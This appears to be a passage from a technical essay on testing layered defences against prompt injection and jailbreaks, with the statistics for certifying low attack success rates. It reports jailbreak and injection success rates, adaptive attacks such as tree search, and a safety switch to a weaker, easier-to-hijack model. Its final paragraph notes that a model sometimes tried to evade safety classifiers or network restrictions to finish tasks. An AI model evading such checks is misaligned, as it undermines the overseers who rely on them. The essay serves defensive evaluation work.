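Layers sometimes interfere with each other, as when a classifier redirects cybersecurity requests sent to Anthropic's Fable models to the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer such a capable model to everyone. The switch is a sensible defence against a user who wants help with hacking, because Opus 4.8 is less capable, but Opus 4.8 is also easier to hijack.

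For the September coding test with the older version of Shade, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by how many requests each model answered:

0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% ≈ 9.3%

The model is one of the layers against prompt injection, and here a safeguard against a different attack class replaced it with a weaker model. The formula at the start of this section cannot represent this, because each added layer multiplies the miss rate by at most one and so can never increase it.

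As in the test with the stronger attacker, the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself may have contained milder attacks, so the true gap between the models may be smaller. The browser test shows the same pattern with a more typical mix of requests. Without the two prompt-injection safeguards, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, and 20 of those attempts succeeded (about one in six). Fable 5.1 handled about 920 attempts itself, and eight succeeded (fewer than one in a hundred). Fable 5's only failure with auto mode on also came after a switch to Opus 4.8.

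This kind of interference also occurs outside prompt injection. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 with the switch to Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 5 behaved better than Opus 4.8. The company still judged the combined system safer, since Opus 4.8 can do less damage. That trade is reasonable, but a defender can make it only by testing the whole system against every class, including those a new safeguard wasn't meant to affect. Anthropic says it is working on the interactions between its classifiers.

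### False alarms accumulate

Wrongful blocks, which accumulate across filters, limit how many detectors a defender can use. With a separate detector for each of 50 attack classes, each wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless traffic, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

That assumes the false alarms are independent. If the detectors all flagged the same odd-looking requests, the total would be 0.5%, and if no two flagged the same request, it would be 25%.

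A general layer checks all traffic for something many attack classes share, such as an action the user never asked for. Four general layers with the same 0.5% false-alarm rate would flag 2.0% of harmless traffic. Even if their broader scope raised that rate to 2% each, they would flag 7.8%.

Giving each of 50 classes four specialised layers would require 200 detectors, which together would flag 63% of harmless requests. Four layers per class are therefore practical only if most of the layers are general. But a fault in a general layer weakens the defence against every class at once, which is a reason to have more than one.

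The defender can cut false alarms by blocking a request only when two detectors agree, but the second detector then increases missed attacks instead of reducing them. For example, two independent detectors might each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests. If either can block, together they miss 1% of attacks and flag 1.0% of harmless requests. If both must agree, they flag 0.0025% of harmless requests but miss 19% of attacks.

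It is often better to respond more mildly to doubtful requests than to make the test for blocking them stricter. The four layers in Patil's simulation wrongly flagged 13.8% of harmless requests, but the system blocked only some of these and marked the rest for attention, which reduced the effective false-positive rate to 2.9%. But an attack that the system only marks can still succeed unless someone acts on the warning in time.

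Anthropic's switch to an older model is another mild response, since a user whose harmless request triggers a classifier still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Anthropic had tuned them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but that Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust.

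## How much testing a required rate demands

The block rates that a target requires are often 99.9% or higher, and someone has to show that the defence reaches them. Suppose a class of attack has a true success rate of u, and a tester makes N independent attempts. The chance that none succeeds is (1 − u)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

N ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so

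u ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, if all N attack attempts fail, we can claim with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 3/N. If the rate were higher, the chance of every attempt failing would be less than 5%. It therefore takes 300 attempts without a success to support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to support one below 0.1%. OpenAI used the same arithmetic when it checked about 100,000 model responses for misbehaviour. In a sample of that size, a problem with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

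At 95% confidence, a defence that is worse than claimed would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true once a defence has passed is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

### Separate and joint tests

A defender who faces n attack classes and accepts a total breach probability of B could certify each class separately to a failure rate of B/n. By the rule of three, that takes 3n/B tests per class with no failures, or 3n²/B tests in all. Doubling the number of classes quadruples the total, because there are twice as many classes and each needs twice as many tests.

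But the budget limits only the sum of the attack success rates, and a claim about the sum is much cheaper to support. Suppose the tester makes m independent attempts in every class. The chance that none of them succeeds is

(1 − u₁)ᵐ × (1 − u₂)ᵐ × … × (1 − uₙ)ᵐ

Since 1 − u is never more than e⁻ᵘ, this chance is at most

e^(−m(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ))

If m is 3/B and the rates add up to more than B, the exponent is below −3 and the probability of a clean result is less than 5%. So 3/B clean tests per class, or 3n/B in all, are enough to support the claim that the sum is below B. The chance of a breach with one attempt per class is then also below B, because it never exceeds the sum.

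| Classes | Failure budget | Tests in all, each class separately | Tests in all, joint claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 1% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 10% | 75,000 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 1% | 750,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 3,000,000 | 30,000 |

For ten classes and a 1% budget, certifying each class separately takes 3,000 tests per class, while the joint claim takes 300 per class. The tester can also run the joint test in 300 rounds, trying all ten classes on one freshly chosen case in each round. The rule of three then applies to the rounds, and only the rounds have to be independent of one another.

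The joint claim is weaker in one respect, because it allows a single class to account for the entire permitted failure rate. An attacker who knows the weakest class and makes ten independent attempts there could have up to a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once after the joint test, compared with 1.0% after separate certification. A defender who expects such an attacker has a reason to run the larger test.

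Both tests also reject many good defences. This table gives the chance of a clean result for ten classes and a 1% budget:

| True sum of attack success rates | Joint test, 3,000 attempts | Separate tests, 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 0.5% | 22% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

A defence ten times better than the budget requires would fail the separate tests 95% of the time. The tester can decide in advance to allow one or two successful attacks, but must then make more attempts. Allowing one success across the whole joint test raises the number of attempts per class from 300 to about 474, and allowing two raises it to about 630.

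### Scenarios count for more than attempts

These calculations assume independent tests, but repeated attempts in one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. In Anthropic's July browser test, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with both safeguards on across 129 environments with ten attempts each. Dividing 3 by the 1,290 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.23% on the attack success rate. But if the attacks always work in some environments and never in others, ten attempts in each are no more informative than one, and the limit is 3/129, or about 2.3%.

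The 2.3% figure is the safer one. It is an upper bound on the share of similar environments in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed. Anthropic would need to test about 300 environments with no successes to lower that bound to 1%. It repeated the test without extended reasoning and again saw no successes, but it used the same 129 environments, so the second run adds little evidence about other environments.

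Survey statisticians have a formula for how much clustering costs. If a tester makes k attempts in each scenario and the outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, then N attempts estimate the average rate about as precisely as

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the computer-use test, Opus 5's 15 or so successes in 2,800 attempts all fell in one of the 14 scenarios, which implies a correlation of about 0.07. The 2,800 attempts were therefore worth about 190 independent ones. Unlimited further attempts in the same 14 scenarios would raise that only to about 200, while doubling the number of scenarios would double it.

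An agent's memory can also make attempts dependent, since one attempt can change how the agent responds to the next. The reliability formulas in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assume independent tasks, and the paper notes that this assumption fails when tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

### Tests that differ from the attacks

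A test run without failures supports a claim only about attacks like those in the test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about ordinary programs. Test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. The problem is worse with attacks because the attacker is looking for inputs the tests missed.

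The jailbreak study of three Claude models gives an idea of the size of the error. Fixed disguises such as ciphers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. With a sample that large, the margin of error is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Yet tree search, an adaptive attack, had a success rate of 8.52%, which is 50 times as high. Another million attempts with the same disguises would have made the first figure more precise, but would not have shown how often tree search succeeds.

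A tester can partly address this by specifying the attacker in the claim, for example "below 1% against this attack tool, with 200 attempts per scenario". Testing can support that claim, but it doesn't cover better tools built later.

### Errors in deciding what succeeded

Testers also need a way to decide which attacks worked. In the browser test, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the injected instruction, which leaves little room for opinion. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the judge has to decide whether an answer is really harmful.

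For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco kept the verdicts of all five AI judges and recalculated the results for every possible vote threshold. The headline figures use a threshold of four votes. The table gives the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion over 15,652 attempts per model.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
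|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Changing only the threshold lowers Opus 4.8's rate from 10.39% to 1.37%. The sampling error on its headline rate is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so the choice of threshold matters far more than the number of attempts. The nine-point range is also 90 times the 0.1% allowed for each of ten classes under a 1% budget. The ranking depends on the threshold too, since Opus 4.8 is the least robust model at the two most lenient settings and Fable 5.1 is at the others.

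Much of the drop at the last step comes from one judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the attempts the panel reviewed, while the other four judges each confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Because all five must agree, the panel could confirm at most 20.0% of the attempts. Franco also read a sample of responses that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content, so a judge who read only the opening would miss them.

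The panel reviewed only responses that an earlier scorer had flagged, so it couldn't find successes that the scorer missed. Missed successes are especially damaging in a test that looks for a run with no successful attacks. If a judge overlooks half of all successful attacks, the tester needs twice as many clean tests to support the same claim. False alarms instead add review work. If the true success rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses, 3,000 tests produce about three real successes and 15 false ones for a person to sort out.

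### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can show by testing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They accept that such a requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of it running for a further time t without failing is then

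t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. An assessor must observe a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a billion more reaches 50%.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for long testing. In one set of test data for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which a clean record from before the fix doesn't rule out. Retraining a language model changes much more than a typical software fix does, so a clean record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

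Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They also show that testing can't establish that backups fail independently. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only when two fail together. If the versions are independent, that happens about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared faults make two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing probably won't reveal it. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

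If each of two layered filters blocks all 300 attacks in its own test, a tester can conclude that each misses less than 1% of attacks. Multiplying the two limits gives a miss rate below 0.01% for the pair, but only if the filters fail independently. Showing that rate without assuming independence takes 30,000 attacks against the pair, all of them blocked.

How much this argument matters for AI depends on the target rate. Testers can demonstrate a rate of 0.1% per class by running thousands of automated attacks in parallel, but they can't feasibly demonstrate the much lower rates that large services need. If an email service faces a million independent injection attempts a year and wants a 90% chance that none succeeds, each attempt can have at most about a one in ten million chance of succeeding. Supporting that claim would take about 28 million independent tests without a successful attack,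 and the tests would have to be representative of future attacks.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, and that doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the procedure for judging each output correct could be trusted. Franco's results fit that description well.

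### Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Recent work on language models tries to measure rare failures without waiting for them to occur at their natural rate. With simple sampling, estimating a 0.01% error rate with a standard error of 1% of its value takes about 100 million samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports about that precision for models with error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. Its method learns which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and samples more of those.

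In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by shifting its internal activity, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 1,000 times more likely to come from the unsafe version, the original model's estimated rate is 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

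Their ordinary sampling also shows that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests a model will answer harmfully if asked repeatedly. Asked 313 plainly harmful requests once each, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, and Phi-4 to 1.0%. Over 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Phi-4 to 27.1%. Rewording a request, even without trying to jailbreak the model, could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

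The unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It raises the threshold in stages, keeping the prompts that produce the most extreme replies and generating similar prompts from those. The final estimate is a product of conditional probabilities. If three stages each keep 10% of prompts and 20% reach the target in the last stage, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer, by spending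 more samples on partly written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure.

These methods can reduce the number of tests enormously, but testers still have to choose what to test. Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities hold for the prompt distribution they constructed and are not estimates of how often a failure will happen in use. OpenAI gets closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, it tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and, for GPT-5.4, finalized its predictions before looking at the usage data. Replaying conversations is a good test for ordinary failures, but it can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

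### Evidence beyond testing

One reply to the 1993 argument is to design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on a rate nobody can measure. *Design for Validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, proposes this as a general method. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, and cite a British nuclear guideline under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A company could likewise assume a modest block rate, however well its model does in tests, and limit what a hijacked agent can do. Even a proof of safety covers only a formal description of the system, so a proof that an agent can't use the payment tool doesn't cover an agent that persuades an employee to pay.

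Another option is to add evidence from before the test. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and assume the worst about everything else. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the aim as preventing dangerously optimistic claims. Salako (2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

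Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a redesign has completely closed a class of attack, but has no view on the success rate if it hasn't. After 300 clean independent attempts, the chance that at least one of the next 300 succeeds is at most 2.6%, whatever the unknown rate. The earlier formula, which assumes no prior evidence, gives 50%. But if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the class is closed, the chance could be as high as 52%, so the clean run provides little assurance.

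Nearly everything therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. A good record provides only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an assessor with no other evidence should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten projects. Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections have a much worse record. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences and broke most of them with adaptive attacks. High confidence in a new defence therefore needs a specific reason, such as a design that removes the agent's access to whatever the attacker wants.

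A defender can also keep collecting evidence after release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer of self-driving cars expands their use in stages and uses each safe stage to justify the next. Small stages limit the risk taken at any one time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run without failure has a 50% chance of failing before it doubles that record, but only a 9% chance of failing before it extends the record by a tenth.

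Monitoring can pick up behaviour that is too rare for most tests. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 random completions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. But the model made these attempts to finish its tasks, not because an attacker directed it. An attacker who has found a working attack can save it until the agent has more users or more valuable data, so an early stage without incidents is better evidence about accidents than about deliberate attacks.
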